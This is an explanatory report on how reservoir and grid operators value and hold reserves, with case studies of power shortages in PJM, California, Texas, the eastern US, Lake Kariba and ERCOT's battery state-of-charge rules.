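A terminal value can help manage a system as large as California's reservoirs. Draper (2001), in *Implicit Stochastic Optimization with Limited Foresight for Reservoir Systems*, criticised models that optimise decades of operation with full knowledge of future inflows. Such a model fills reservoirs before a drought and leaves them low before wet years, which no real operator could do. Operators in the western United States can predict inflow fairly well from the spring snowpack, but only until the water year ends in September. Draper therefore split the problem into one-year runs and gave each run a carryover storage value function, a terminal value for the water left in the reservoirs at the end of the year.

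In the version that Khadem, Rougé and Harou (2020), in *What do economic water storage valuations reveal*, describe, two numbers define the function for each reservoir. One, p₁, is the value of an extra unit when the reservoir is at its minimum level, and the other, p₂, is its value when the reservoir is full. In between, the value of an extra unit changes in a straight line:

P(S) = p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) × (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min).

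The area under this line from S_min to S is the total value of the stored water.

Khadem, Rougé and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Economic Value of Interannual Reservoir Storage in Water Resource Systems*, searched for the best values to place on water stored in 30 Central Valley reservoirs. A computer tested a set of 60 values by running 72 years of historical inflows one year at a time, then used the economic result to generate better sets. For Shasta, the largest of the reservoirs, an extra million cubic metres was worth about $51,700 at the minimum level and $7,500 when the reservoir was full. The $7,500 is almost exactly what that water earns in hydropower, so drought protection adds almost nothing to the value of the last unit in a full reservoir.

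With these values, the average water shortage was 80% smaller than in a simulation of historical operations, and the cost of shortages was 98% lower. The historical operators held back too much water, keeping more in the reservoirs than the optimised plan did, and their region pumped more groundwater and had more shortages. Part of the gain is unrealistic because the model was given each year's inflows in advance. Real operators don't have this information, which is one reason for them to be more cautious.

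In the 2020 study, Khadem and colleagues also reversed the search to find the values that would best reproduce historical storage. These were typically higher than the optimal values. They note that the difference may reflect legal and institutional limits that the model omits, as well as the operators' caution.

Ignoring the following year leads to the opposite error. *The Economic Value of Carryover Storage in California's Water Supply System* (Arnold, 2021) extended the method to most of the state and compared it with one-year runs that put almost no value on leftover water. Valuing carryover water reduced costs by roughly $40 million to $120 million a year. Perfect knowledge of future inflows would have saved another $150 million to $180 million, so a good terminal value recovers only part of the loss from a short planning horizon.

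### When the forecast is doubtful

So far the manager has known the probabilities. When they are uncertain, there are three common ways to choose a reserve. The first is to minimise expected loss, using the best available probabilities. The second is a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a shortfall, for example to 10%. The third is robust planning, which prepares for the worst case within a stated range. A milder version, tail-risk planning, minimises the average loss across the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth.

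Suppose the peak in the three-period example has only a 10% chance of needing 8 units, and the manager has to commit to a plan in advance. The table compares the three rules when the penalty for each unmet unit is 5 and when it is 50.

| Rule | Held if an unmet unit costs 5 | Expected total | Held if an unmet unit costs 50 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
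| Shortfall probability of 10% at most | 4 | 4 | 4 | −14 |
| Best worst case | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

The chance constraint makes the manager hold too little in the expensive case because it counts shortfalls without regard to their size or cost. It can also make the manager hold too much. In the battery example, a 10% limit gives the correct reserve of 89 MWh when energy is worth ten times as much in the evening. If evening energy is worth only $80, the same limit still requires 89 MWh, although the best amount is 65 MWh, and the owner loses about $560 on average. A chance constraint works well when its limit comes from the costs or from a reliability standard that a regulator requires the manager to meet. Sometimes no plan can satisfy the constraint. If demand reaches 110 MWh on one evening in eight, a 100 MWh battery can't meet a 10% limit even when full.

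Worst-case planning holds too much in reserve when the worst case is very unlikely or would do little harm. In the first case in the table, it gives up half the achievable total to avoid a shortfall that happens one time in ten. It suits decisions where a shortfall would be disastrous and the probabilities are little more than guesses. But the planner still has to choose the range of needs to cover, and a plan that allows for up to 8 units will fall short if the peak needs 10.

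Minimising expected cost balances the two errors correctly if the probabilities and costs are right. If the forecast leaves out severe peaks, the reserve will be too small, and a more elaborate method won't correct that. In the Manantali study, Affognon and colleagues compared a plan based on many inflow scenarios with a simpler plan that ignored uncertainty. They found no detectable difference in cost or unmet demand across 50 paired simulations. The scenarios represented dry conditions poorly, which is when holding extra water should help most.

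Tail-risk planning offers some protection against such errors. In *InFlow*, Affognon and colleagues multiply the probability of each possible future by e^(γ × cost), then rescale the results to add up to one. Setting γ to zero leaves the forecast unchanged, and a larger γ gives more weight to higher-cost futures. For two equally likely futures whose costs differ by 1, a γ of 2 raises the weight of the higher-cost one from 50% to 88%.

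They tested this on 3,000 simulated inflow paths for their synthetic reservoir. A γ of 5 raised the average cost by 4.6% but lowered the average cost of the worst tenth of years by 11.2%. A γ of 2 raised the average by only 0.2% and still lowered the cost of the worst tenth by 4.2%. When dry-season inflow was 40% lower than the planner had assumed, a γ of 5 had no detectable effect on the average cost but still cut the cost of the worst tenth by 11.5%. Most of the extra caution came in the weeks when the reservoir could still store more water. The setting made less difference during the drought, because water was already scarce.

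The choice between these rules matters less if the manager can wait for better information. If the manager will learn the size of the peak before period 2, the best first step is to spend 2 units, however likely a large peak is. Let p be the probability that the peak needs 8 units. The eighth unit carried forward is worth 1 + 4p, always more than the 1 it would earn now, but the ninth is worth only p. With a 10% chance of a large peak, this plan has an expected total of 5.6, compared with 4 for the best plan fixed in advance. Waiting loses nothing here only because period 2 offers other uses for the units. Without them, the manager should keep the eighth unit only if the chance of a large peak were above 20%.

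## How have power grids run short at peaks they could foresee?

Grid planners use forecasts and reserve rules much like those described above, yet grids have still run short during forecast heatwaves and cold spells. In the United States, official inquiries usually follow, led mainly by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. People, not AI agents, made the decisions in the events below, using conventional forecasting and market software. An agent that schedules maintenance, sells power or commits reserves would face the same choices.

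### PJM, October 2026

PJM runs the grid in 13 US states and Washington, D.C. Demand there is highest in summer and winter, so the owners of power stations and lines do most of their maintenance in spring and fall. In October 2026, the weather turned unusually warm while a third of the generating fleet was out of service, much of it to prepare for a known peak, the coming winter.

On Friday 9 October, PJM (2026) forecast peak demand of about 102,000 MW for the following Monday and 104,000 MW for Tuesday, with about 70,000 MW of generation out of service. Outages of that size were typical for the season, but PJM still issued a Capacity Advisory, a new kind of warning that it may have to call plants back from maintenance. PJM's *Operations Update* (2026) of Tuesday 13 October forecast a peak of 112,447 MW for that day, 8% more than Friday's forecast, and 113,312 MW for Wednesday.

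PJM and the plant owners brought back about 10,000 MW, which reduced the outages to just over 61,000 MW, according to *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* by Souder (2026), who directs PJM's system operations. The size of PJM's fleet helps us estimate roughly how much depended on those 10,000 MW. In a review of September's hot weather, PJM (2026) equated 37,916 MW of outages with 20.7% of its capacity, which implies a fleet of about 183,000 MW.

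| GW | Tuesday, as forecast on 9 October | Wednesday, with no plants recalled | Wednesday, with 10 GW recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 183 | 183 | 183 |
| Out of service | 70 | 71 | 61 |
| Remaining capacity | 113 | 112 | 122 |
| Forecast demand | 104 | 113 | 113 |
| Difference | 9 | −1 | 9 |

Without the recall, PJM's capacity would have been less than forecast demand, not counting imports or voluntary cuts in consumption. The outages were almost exactly as large as PJM had expected, so the unexpected factor was demand.

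The real margin was smaller than the table suggests. Some of the plants are solar and produce nothing after sunset, and congested lines can keep others from delivering their full output. PJM also has to keep an operating reserve and honour its firm exports. PJM's *Operations Update* (2026) of 16 October forecast demand of 94,573 MW and outages of about 72,000 MW for 19 October. The same subtraction leaves more than 16 GW, yet PJM issued another Capacity Advisory.

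PJM therefore drew on other reserves too. On 13 and 14 October it called on customers who had agreed in advance to cut their consumption in return for payment, an arrangement known as demand response. It also recalled non-firm exports, which are sales that the seller may cancel. A federal emergency order allowed it to switch data centres to their own backup generators, but it did not need to. PJM got through the week without blackouts.

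It could have tried to recall still more plants. About 15,000 MW of the outages came from breakdowns and other unplanned losses, but most of the remaining 46,000 MW was for planned work. Souder explains that cancelling more of that work would have risked leaving plants unprepared for winter.

For that winter's peak, PJM (2026) expects 182,426 MW of capacity, demand of about 147,500 MW and exports of about 3,200 MW. This leaves about 31,700 MW to cover outages and reserves. During a storm in December 2022, PJM lost about 46,000 MW. Losing that much again would leave it more than 14,000 MW short, unless it stopped exports and called on demand response.

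Suppose that skipping maintenance raises a plant's chance of failing in a severe cold spell by ten percentage points (an invented figure). Recalling 10,000 MW from maintenance in October then reduces the capacity available in that cold spell by an average of 1,000 MW. The recall is worthwhile if it prevents a blackout in October, but not if PJM could have managed without it. PJM can reduce the expected loss by finishing some of the postponed work later in the autumn. But "we can't simply defer them indefinitely," Paul Dajewski, a senior manager at PJM, said of the maintenance outages.

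Maintenance had made a moderate level of demand dangerous. On 1 September, demand reached about 152,800 MW, nearly 40,000 MW more than the October forecast, but outages were only about 15,500 MW, so roughly 15,000 MW remained by the same calculation. PJM also had reason to expect warm weather in the maintenance season, because FERC's *2026 Summer Energy Market and Electric Reliability Assessment* (2026) had advised operators in May to allow for above-normal temperatures beyond the traditional summer when they coordinate outages.

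### California, August 2020

On 14 and 15 August 2020, during extreme heat across the western United States, California's grid operator, CAISO, ordered rotating outages, in which utilities disconnect one group of customers after another. The outages cut about 1,000 MW of demand on the first evening and 500 MW on the second. The *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020), by CAISO, the state's utility regulator (CPUC) and its energy commission (CEC), found no single root cause. It attributed the outages to demand above the planning targets, a shortage of supply in the early evening, and day-ahead market practices that made the shortage worse.

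California required electricity suppliers to secure 15% more capacity than they needed for a "1-in-2" peak, which demand has an even chance of exceeding in a given year. The market monitor at CAISO, the state's main grid operator, concluded in *Report on System Market Issues August and September* (2020) that this requirement was insufficient for that summer's conditions.

The 15% margin did not mean that California could handle demand 15% above the forecast, because it also had to cover operating reserves and plant breakdowns. For a forecast peak of 40,000 MW, the rule requires 46,000 MW of capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that the operator has to keep 6% of demand as operating reserve and that 5% of capacity is broken down. The reserve uses 2,400 MW and the breakdowns remove 2,300 MW. That leaves 1,300 MW for hotter weather than expected, so demand can be only about 3% above the forecast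 before the operator runs short.

Some of the capacity California had contracted was also unavailable when the state needed it. Demand is highest in the late afternoon, but net demand peaks later, when solar output has fallen and people are still using their air conditioners. FERC (2020) compared the contracted capacity with what each type of plant was supplying at 6:51 pm on 14 August, near the peak in net demand. The market monitor found that contracted plants did not have enough available capacity to meet demand during the hours when net demand was highest. CAISO (2020) reports that about 9% of the contracted capacity from imports and hydroelectric plants was unavailable in real time.

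The heat also forced 1,400 to 2,000 MW of gas-fired capacity out of service, according to Energy-Storage.news' *California power outage report says generation-plus-storage crucial to prevent it happening again*. Demand response delivered less than CAISO had called for. The gas outages alone were larger than the cuts on either evening, so any one of several improvements might have prevented the cuts.

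One of the market practices allowed CAISO to commit the same supply twice. Electricity suppliers scheduled less demand for the next day than their customers actually used. The schedules therefore showed a surplus, and the day-ahead market accepted exports against it. When demand came in higher than scheduled, CAISO had to serve both its own customers and the exports. The total volume of exports overstates the harm, because the market monitor's figures show that extra imports arrived in real time and offset part of them. The Columbian reported that CAISO later pledged to change its market so that power would not leave the state when the system was short.

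CAISO still had capacity in its operating reserve when it disconnected customers. If it had used all of that reserve to serve the evening peak, the next power station to fail could have caused an uncontrolled blackout over a much larger area. Cutting a small amount of demand in rotation does less harm. CAISO's error was to enter the evening without enough capacity for both the peak and the reserve.

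### Texas in 2021 and the eastern states in 2022

In its seasonal assessment of November 2020, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, forecast a winter peak of 57,699 MW, or 67,208 MW in extreme weather. It expected to have more than 82,000 MW of capacity. Demand reached 69,871 MW during the cold in February 2021, only 4% above the extreme forecast.

The plants failed on a much larger scale. ERCOT had an average of 34,000 MW out of service for more than two consecutive days, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). Subtracting this from the capacity in the seasonal assessment leaves about 48,000 MW, more than 20,000 MW below peak demand. ERCOT ordered cuts of up to 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to the inquiry's findings in American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas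 grid failures*. Cuts in neighbouring regions brought the total to 23,418 MW, the most that grid operators had ever ordered in the United States.

More plants of the same kind would have been a poor remedy. About 41% of the capacity in the assessment was unavailable. If additional plants had failed at the same rate, Texas would have needed roughly 34,000 MW more capacity to supply the missing 20,000 MW.

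Most of the affected plants should have withstood the cold. Fox Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities* quotes the inquiry's finding that 81% of freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the plant's stated design temperature. More than 20 plants had no plan for winter weather. A planner who trusted the stated temperatures would have counted on thousands of megawatts that were likely to fail.

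Much the same happened over a wider area just before Christmas 2022, when Winter Storm Elliott hit the eastern half of the country. Insurance Journal (2023), citing the joint inquiry, reported that unplanned losses of generation exceeded 90,000 MW. According to Power Magazine, this was nearly 40% more than in the 2021 storm, and Elliott was the fifth winter storm in 11 years to threaten the grid's reliability. Utilities in the southeast cut about 5,400 MW of demand.

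PJM expected to have almost 29,000 MW more capacity than it needed on 23 December. Demand was about 8,000 MW above forecast, which the surplus could have absorbed. But as plants failed, outages grew to about 46,000 MW by the next morning. PJM avoided blackouts of its own with the help of demand response, emergency measures and a public appeal to save electricity.

Gas shortages were one reason so many plants failed together. Extreme cold can freeze gas wells and processing equipment while homes are burning more gas for heating, so many power stations can lose their fuel at once. Some gas equipment also needs electricity, so a power cut can reduce the fuel supply further. In a statement published by FERC after Elliott, NERC's president, Jim Robb, called for urgent action on the gas and power systems' dependence on each other.

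### The cold of early 2026

The grid did better in January and February 2026. Texas got through Winter Storm Fern without an emergency alert, a public appeal to save power or a systemwide outage, according to ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026). In PJM's region, demand exceeded 130,000 MW for eight days in a row.

In a joint review published in September 2026, FERC and NERC found that generator outages during Fern and a second storm, Gianna, were about as large as in the Arctic weather of January 2025, but that performance had improved on earlier winter storms. They credited better preparation, cold-weather standards and lessons from previous inquiries, and also mentioned early commitments by generators. Operators who know days ahead that their plant will have to run can buy fuel and start it up before the worst of the cold. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter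 storms* (Howland, 2026) adds that power transfers between regions played a key role in avoiding planned blackouts.

Other factors also eased the strain that winter, so it does not show how well these measures work on their own. Federal emergency orders made more plants available, for example by relaxing pollution limits. Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026) reports that late January was warmer than PJM had expected, and that closed schools and offices reduced demand. Robb said the difficulties had brought the system "close to the edge".

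### Which shortages could a better reserve policy have prevented?

These events had four main causes, and most involved more than one.

| Cause | Clearest examples | Could a better policy for holding reserves have prevented the shortage? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | California 2020, PJM 2026 | Often, when the error is modest |
| Reserves that failed together | Texas 2021, eastern states 2022 | Rarely, unless the reserves can withstand the same weather |
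| Reserves promised twice or exported | California 2020 | Often, but a neighbour may then run short |
| Margin used for maintenance | PJM 2026 | Partly, at some cost to the next peak |

Grids can guard against forecast error by holding a larger reserve. California's cuts on the first evening were only about 2% of demand, so a reserve margin two or three percentage points higher would probably have prevented them, if the extra plants could run after sunset. In Texas, three more percentage points would have added about 2,000 MW of nominal capacity, a tenth of what ERCOT had to cut.

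An average failure rate can hide the danger when reserves fail together. Suppose a planner has ten plants of 1,000 MW, and each has a 10% chance of being unavailable in a cold spell. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing four or more plants is about 1.3%. Now suppose that five of the plants depend on one gas pipeline, which freezes in one cold spell out of five, and that the other five never fail. The average loss is still 1,000 MW, but the chance of losing four or more plants is 20%. A planner who knew about the pipeline would count those five plants as a single risk and look for reserves with a different fuel supply. Protecting the pipeline from frost might cost less. The reviews of 2021 and 2022 accordingly concentrated on cold-weather standards and gas infrastructure.

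Promising the same power twice is easier to prevent because it is largely a bookkeeping problem. An operator can check exports against its own demand forecast, rather than the demand suppliers choose to schedule, and can sell uncertain surpluses only on terms that let it recall them. But a recall takes power from the region that bought it. If the same heat or cold covers both regions, the recall only moves the shortage, so a planner should count on imports only to the extent that the neighbour is likely to have power to spare.

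In October 2026, Britain's grid operator, NESO, had to use emergency assistance from neighbouring countries (*Emergency Assistance*, 2026). NESO ranks this assistance fourth in its order of actions, to be used close to real time. It requires spare capacity on the undersea cables and can end at any moment. An operator that counts this help as part of its reserve may lose it when the neighbour's own margin shrinks.

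Blocking exports can also be the wrong decision. On 21 September 2026, NESO blocked exports on Britain's cables to Denmark and Norway for the following evening because it expected a very small margin. *Britain Shut Its Cables for a Shortage That Never Came* (Watts, 2026) found that Britain had a surplus more often than a deficit that evening. NESO never issued a margin notice, though the restriction may have helped to avoid one, which is among its stated purposes. But if Britain would have had enough power anyway, the restriction gave up useful trade for no benefit.

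An operator can approve less maintenance at one time, but the same work then takes longer. Before the recall, PJM's planned outages came to about 56,000 MW. If PJM had limited them to 46,000 MW from the start and owners had the same amount of work to do, a season that normally runs from mid-September to early December would have lasted until about Christmas, which is when Winter Storm Elliott struck in 2022. A strict limit in October would therefore have increased the risk in December.

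The operator can instead plan for some of the maintenance to be interruptible, since a plant that can return within two days is a kind of reserve. If owners schedule the longest jobs for the weeks when warm or cold weather is least likely, and leave enough short ones for the riskier weeks, the operator can respond to a bad forecast without keeping the whole fleet idle in advance. PJM's 10,000 MW served this purpose in October. Demand response can cover part of the remaining risk, but PJM already used it on 15 days in 2025 and 2026, compared with eight in the previous ten years.

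## What happens when stored energy or water is used too early?

Most of the grid shortages described so far involved power stations that had broken down, frozen or been shut down for repair. A shortage can also happen while all the equipment works, because somebody has already used the stored energy or water.

The battery in the eclipse example, with 100 MW of output and 50 MWh of energy, is empty after half an hour at full output. Its owner can still offer 100 MW for the next hour, and usually nobody will notice that the energy for the second half hour is missing. This can happen in Texas because ERCOT buys its reserves hour by hour and in megawatts. Woodfin and Seely (2023), in *NPRR Comments and Position Statement*, explain that a battery with a 50 MW reserve duty needs 50 MWh at the start of the hour to be sure of meeting it, and another 50 MWh by the start of the next hour if it has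 the same duty then. ERCOT's software could not stop owners from selling reserves for more consecutive hours than their batteries could cover.

ERCOT rarely needs a reserve for a whole hour, so a battery owner could collect the reserve payment and also sell some of the same energy in the market without consequence. Between 1 June and 24 August 2023, an average of about 25% of the batteries providing upward reserves held too little charge. The median shortfall was about 7% of the energy required for the hour, so a battery would run out about four minutes early if ERCOT needed the full amount for the full hour. Other plants usually filled the gap, and ERCOT knew of no serious consequences when Woodfin and Seely wrote on 28 August, nine days before a grid emergency in Texas. But batteries were already supplying 65% of responsive reserve, which steadies the grid after a sudden failure.

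### Texas, 6 September 2023

A grid's frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation. In Texas it should stay between 59.9 and 60.1 Hz. The times below come from Woodfin's *System Operations Update* (2023) and the American Public Power Association's (2023) summary of ERCOT's report to its regulator.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:57 pm | ERCOT starts releasing contingency reserve, eventually 2,600 MW |
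| 3:06 pm | ERCOT starts releasing slower, offline reserve, up to about 255 MW |
| 5–6 pm | Demand peaks at 82,705 MW |
| 6:59 pm | ERCOT releases 1,100 MW of responsive reserve |
| 7:10 pm | Frequency starts to fall |
| 7:14 pm | ERCOT orders switching on the network to bring back some curtailed generation |
| 7:25 pm | Frequency reaches 59.77 Hz and ERCOT declares a level 2 emergency |
| 7:37 pm | Frequency is back at 60 Hz |
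| 8:37 pm | ERCOT returns to normal operations |

The emergency declaration let ERCOT call on large customers who are paid to disconnect, and nobody lost power involuntarily. ERCOT's monthly report (2023) lists 1,593 MW of this load, though the time it gives, 5:26 pm, appears to be two hours early.

Much of this was foreseeable. It was 105°F in Dallas, and demand was still high when solar output faded. The sun sets about half an hour earlier in early September than in early August, which brought the loss of solar power closer to the peak in demand. Wind was less predictable. The Austin television station KVUE reported that turbines generated about a third of their daily average for the previous month.

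ERCOT began using its contingency reserve more than four hours before the frequency fell, because it forecast too little capacity for the next ten minutes. It kept the reserve deployed for almost six hours. A gas plant can run that long, but the service required only two hours of sustained output, and few batteries could have lasted much longer. The seven Texas batteries owned by Enel, an energy company, could deliver 520 MW and store 780 MWh, enough for an hour and a half at full output.

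Batteries provided about 13% of contingency reserve that summer. The same share on 6 September would have been about 340 MW, and a battery with two hours of energy discharging at full power from 2:57 would have been empty by 5:00. Many probably waited, since a release only makes the reserve available to the market and battery owners tend to ask high prices. According to Insurance Journal, batteries sent a record 2,172 MW to the grid minutes before the emergency, just under 3% of supply. Much of the fleet clearly still had charge.

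### How much did the empty batteries matter?

There are two explanations for the emergency, and ERCOT has given both.

The better documented factor is a transmission limit. South Texas had power to spare, but sending it north overloaded a major line. Losing another line could then have had severe consequences, so ERCOT ordered generators in the south to cut 1,590 MW. Woodfin and Ögelman (2023) wrote in *Summer 2023 Operational and Market Review*, prepared for ERCOT's board, that the need to manage this constraint contributed to the emergency. They also wrote that batteries had contributed meaningfully to energy and reserves over the summer.

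The other explanation is that some of the reserve didn't exist. ERCOT's instruments showed more than 2,000 MW of reserve able to respond to a fall in frequency, and with that much available, the frequency should not have dropped so far. The operators doubted the reading and acted on the frequency instead. More than five months after the emergency, Woodfin (2024) stated in *PUCT Remand of NPRR1186*, a presentation on battery rules, that several batteries with reserve duties had run out of energy that day. He did not say how many megawatts they had promised.

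Empty batteries would explain a reserve reading that was too high, but so would power stations that reported wrong data or failed to respond. Woodfin had mentioned both of these in October 2023, while ERCOT was still investigating. Plautz (2023) reported in *Can Texas stave off its next grid emergency?* that ERCOT's chief operating officer, Woody Rickerson, told regulators that no single plant's failure had caused the drop.

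The shortfalls that Woodfin and Seely measured over the summer were small. If a quarter of Texas's 3,518 MW of batteries had each been 7% short, about 60 MW would have been missing, compared with the 1,590 MW that the transmission limit held back. The shortfall on 6 September may have been several times larger, because ERCOT used its reserves for hours that day. But it would have to be about 26 times larger to match the effect of the transmission limit.

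The transmission limit was therefore probably the main reason the margin was small. It does not explain why the frequency fell while the instruments still showed 2,000 MW in reserve, but depleted batteries may be part of the reason. Full batteries would have given the operators more time, though the operators might not have needed it without the transmission limit.

### The fight over state of charge

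ERCOT's proposed remedy is often linked to the emergency but is older. ERCOT's *NPRR1186*, a request to revise the market rules, dates from 22 June 2023. It would have required each battery to hold enough energy at every moment to meet its reserve duty for the rest of the hour:

required charge = reserve duty in MW × hours left.

For a 50 MW duty, that is 50 MWh at the start of the hour, 25 MWh halfway through and nothing at the end.

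Contingency reserve was harder, because the rules defined it as a two-hour service that ERCOT buys one hour at a time. A battery with a 50 MW duty would have needed 100 MWh at six o'clock. If ERCOT then used all 50 MW until seven, the battery would have 50 MWh left, but it would need 100 MWh again if it had the same duty in the next hour. It could never use the last 50 MWh, and it would have to recharge during a shortage. Eolian (2023), a battery company, objected that this would add twice the reserve amount to net demand, since a battery that switches from supplying 50 MW to drawing 50 MW leaves the grid 100 MW worse off.

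Woodfin and Seely replied that nobody has to sell reserves, and that an owner could offer fewer megawatts, skip alternate hours or pass the duty to another plant. They were right, but Eolian was also right that a reserve is of little use if nobody may touch it in an emergency, and ERCOT conceded this for times of scarcity. In the revised version that Woodfin (2023) presented to the board in *ERCOT Comments on NPRR 1186*, the required charge for contingency reserve fell from 50 MWh to zero within each hour. This freed the stranded energy, but a battery could now follow the rule until seven o'clock and start its next hour of duty empty. ERCOT wanted to discourage this by taking back payments from owners whose batteries were short of charge and disqualifying repeat offenders.

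In January 2024, *Order Remanding NPRR1186* from the state's regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, removed the paragraph that made holding enough charge a compliance requirement. Commissioners pointed out that gas and coal plants faced no similar penalties, Utility Dive reported. "Gas plants fail. Nuclear plants fail. Coal plants fail," said commissioner James Glotfelty, quoted in Energy-Storage.news' *Regulator quashes ERCOT's proposed state-of-charge rules for BESS*. Most of the companies that opposed the rule owned batteries, and the only filing in support came from Shell, which runs gas plants in Texas as well as some batteries.

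ERCOT had argued that gas and coal plants nearly always have enough fuel, which was a weak argument in Texas, where gas plants had run out of fuel in February 2021. ERCOT's better argument was that a battery owner knows in advance how much energy the battery holds. An owner who sells a reserve and then sells the energy behind it fails to deliver by choice, whereas most breakdowns are accidents. A rule against selling reserves without the fuel to back them, applied to every kind of plant, might have met the commissioners' objection.

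The rest of the revision took effect in June 2024. It let ERCOT's dispatch software preserve the charge a battery needed for its reserve duties, and let its planning software account for stored energy for the first time. But ERCOT now had to judge compliance by megawatts alone, regardless of how long a battery could sustain them.

### How ERCOT counts stored energy now

ERCOT has since redesigned its market to choose energy and reserves together every few minutes. For the new market, ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2025) set a required duration of 30 minutes for responsive reserve and for regulation, which makes small continuous corrections. The requirement is one hour for contingency reserve and still four hours for non-spinning reserve, the slower kind that ERCOT uses when its forecasts are wrong for hours. A companion rule, *NOGRR277*, took effect on 5 December 2025.

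The most a battery can promise is now its maximum output or its stored energy divided by the required duration, whichever is smaller. For the battery with 100 MW and 50 MWh, if it provides only one service at a time, this gives:

| Service | Required duration | Most it can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation or responsive reserve | 30 minutes | 100 MW |
| Contingency reserve | 1 hour | 50 MW |
| Non-spinning reserve | 4 hours | 12.5 MW |

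How long a battery should be able to supply reserve depends on how long other help takes to arrive. ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2025) justify the one-hour figure on the grounds that most extreme forecast errors, and all but one of the releases of contingency reserve for ramping, had lasted between 30 and 60 minutes. For non-spinning reserve, ERCOT found that half the time the next power station it had ordered to start was about six hours away, so a one-hour battery would run out long before the station could help.

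Battery owners disliked the four-hour rule. Plus Power's *NPRR Comments* (2025) point out that it had previously applied only when a battery qualified for the service, not in real time. The independent market monitor recommended one hour. Reimers (2025), in *NPRR Comments*, had called the cut from two hours to one for contingency reserve a step in the right direction. Regulators kept the four-hour rule anyway, and analysts at Capstone expected gas plant owners to benefit at the expense of battery owners, according to Utility Dive. A requirement that is too long keeps out batteries that could have covered shorter events.

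By 2026 ERCOT had the opposite measurement problem. Its real-time software uses the charge each battery reports at that moment. But when ERCOT decides hours ahead whether to order more power stations to start, it relies on a plan from the owner that gives the battery's expected charge at the start of each hour. Leaving out the energy that reserves may use, the software assumes that

energy supplied = charge at the start of this hour − charge at the start of the next.

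Many owners submit the same state of charge for every hour, so the software calculates that their batteries will supply nothing all evening, however full they are. *Impact of Energy Storage Resource (ESR) State of Charge (SOC)* (Skiles, 2026) compared the plans with what batteries did between 7 and 10 pm on three days in May.

| Date | Discharge in owners' plans | Actual discharge | Largest energy shortage in ERCOT's study |
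|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May | 6.2 GWh | 16.6 GWh | 2,400 MW |
| 12 May | 7.8 GWh | 18.5 GWh | 6,700 MW |
| 28 May | 7.1 GWh | 17.7 GWh | 5,200 MW |

For the evening of 28 May, the software recommended starting every available offline power station, a total of 4,600 MW, and still forecast a shortage. Skiles then reran the studies with the batteries' actual charge. The recommendations for 9 May disappeared, and those for the other two days fell substantially. The test uses hindsight, since nobody knows in the morning exactly how batteries will behave that evening, and starting more plants would have changed that behaviour. Even so, plans that leave out more than half of the batteries' discharge are a poor basis for starting power stations.

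In 2023, Texas counted energy that some batteries didn't have, a mistake that risks a blackout. In 2026, it failed to count energy that was available in batteries, which wastes fuel and money. Operators who learn to expect false alarms may also be slower to act on a real one.

Texas's battery fleet has become much more useful on summer evenings. Golding and Taylor report in *Batteries, solar help keep the lights on in Texas but more needed* that batteries supplied 7.1 GW at 8 pm on 30 July 2025. Their owners had charged them at about $20 per MWh in the late morning and sold the power at about $400 per MWh. ERCOT issued no conservation appeals that summer, compared with 11 in the summer of 2023.

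Winter is harder because there may be no cheap power to refill with. Before one cold morning in February 2025, battery owners paid more than $100 per MWh to charge overnight because they expected to profit from day-ahead prices above $800 at breakfast time. The batteries then supplied up to 4.5 GW. Charging overnight worked for one morning, but Golding and Taylor doubt how much the fleet could do in a freeze that lasts for days. By late 2025, the whole fleet could store 19 GWh, less than three hours at its July output.

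### California's evening requirement

After the outages of August 2020, California's grid operator, CAISO, introduced a minimum state-of-charge requirement for batteries that suppliers had contracted to meet the state's capacity rules. The requirement applied only on days for which the day-ahead process had not found enough supply. On those days, a battery had to keep enough energy for the evening discharge in its day-ahead schedule. Without the requirement, CAISO's real-time dispatch, which plans only a short time ahead, might empty the battery at four in the afternoon for a small saving. CAISO later replaced the requirement with the power to order individual batteries to hold their charge, and it compensates owners for the sales they lose.

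The requirement's effect is hard to isolate. In September 2022, California broke its demand record and avoided rotating outages. But the state had also sent a text message asking residents to save power, which cut demand within minutes, and high evening prices already gave battery owners a reason to save their charge until then.

### Lake Kariba

An empty battery can be full again the next day, but a large reservoir may take years to recover. Lake Kariba, on the Zambezi between Zambia and Zimbabwe, is the world's largest artificial lake by volume. The Zambezi River Authority, owned by both governments, decides each year how much water the two national power companies may run through their turbines.

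The Authority allotted 45 billion cubic metres of water for 2022, half to each company. By late November, less than 5% of the lake's usable water was left. The Authority told Zimbabwe's power company that it had used more than its share for the year and should stop generating until January. Zimbabwe was already cutting off power to customers for much of the day, and Zambia began rationing power in December.

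The overuse made matters worse, but it was too small to explain why the lake was almost empty. Inflow had been poor, and the Authority had allotted a great deal of water. The year's allocation was more than two-thirds of the roughly 65 billion cubic metres of usable water that Kariba holds when full. If both companies had hedged, as described earlier, by using 10% less water from March onwards, they would have saved about 3.4 billion cubic metres by the end of November, roughly doubling what was left. Stopping a power station in late November cut electricity output far more sharply, when there was little water left to save.

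The lake was still mostly empty when a severe drought arrived in 2024. The Authority cut the allocation to 16 billion cubic metres, 29 billion less than in 2022, and Zambia had its worst power cuts in decades. A half-full lake would have held more water than that 29 billion cubic metre reduction.

### New Zealand's contingent storage

New Zealand gets more than half its electricity from hydropower, and its lakes hold only a few weeks' worth of national demand. A formal rule restricts when part of that water can be released. The power company Meridian normally may not draw Lake Pukaki, the country's largest hydro store, below a set level. The five metres below that level hold about 545 GWh of contingent storage, enough to generate 500 MW for about six weeks.

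Transpower, the grid operator, decides when that water becomes available. It models the power system using decades of historical inflows, expected demand and the available thermal plants. It then publishes risk curves, which show how much stored water corresponds to a given chance of running out. The curves change with the season and with news about gas supply or broken plants. Power companies can use the contingent water once storage falls to the relevant boundary. Everyone can see how close storage is to that boundary, and a company cannot release the water on its own just to sell more power.

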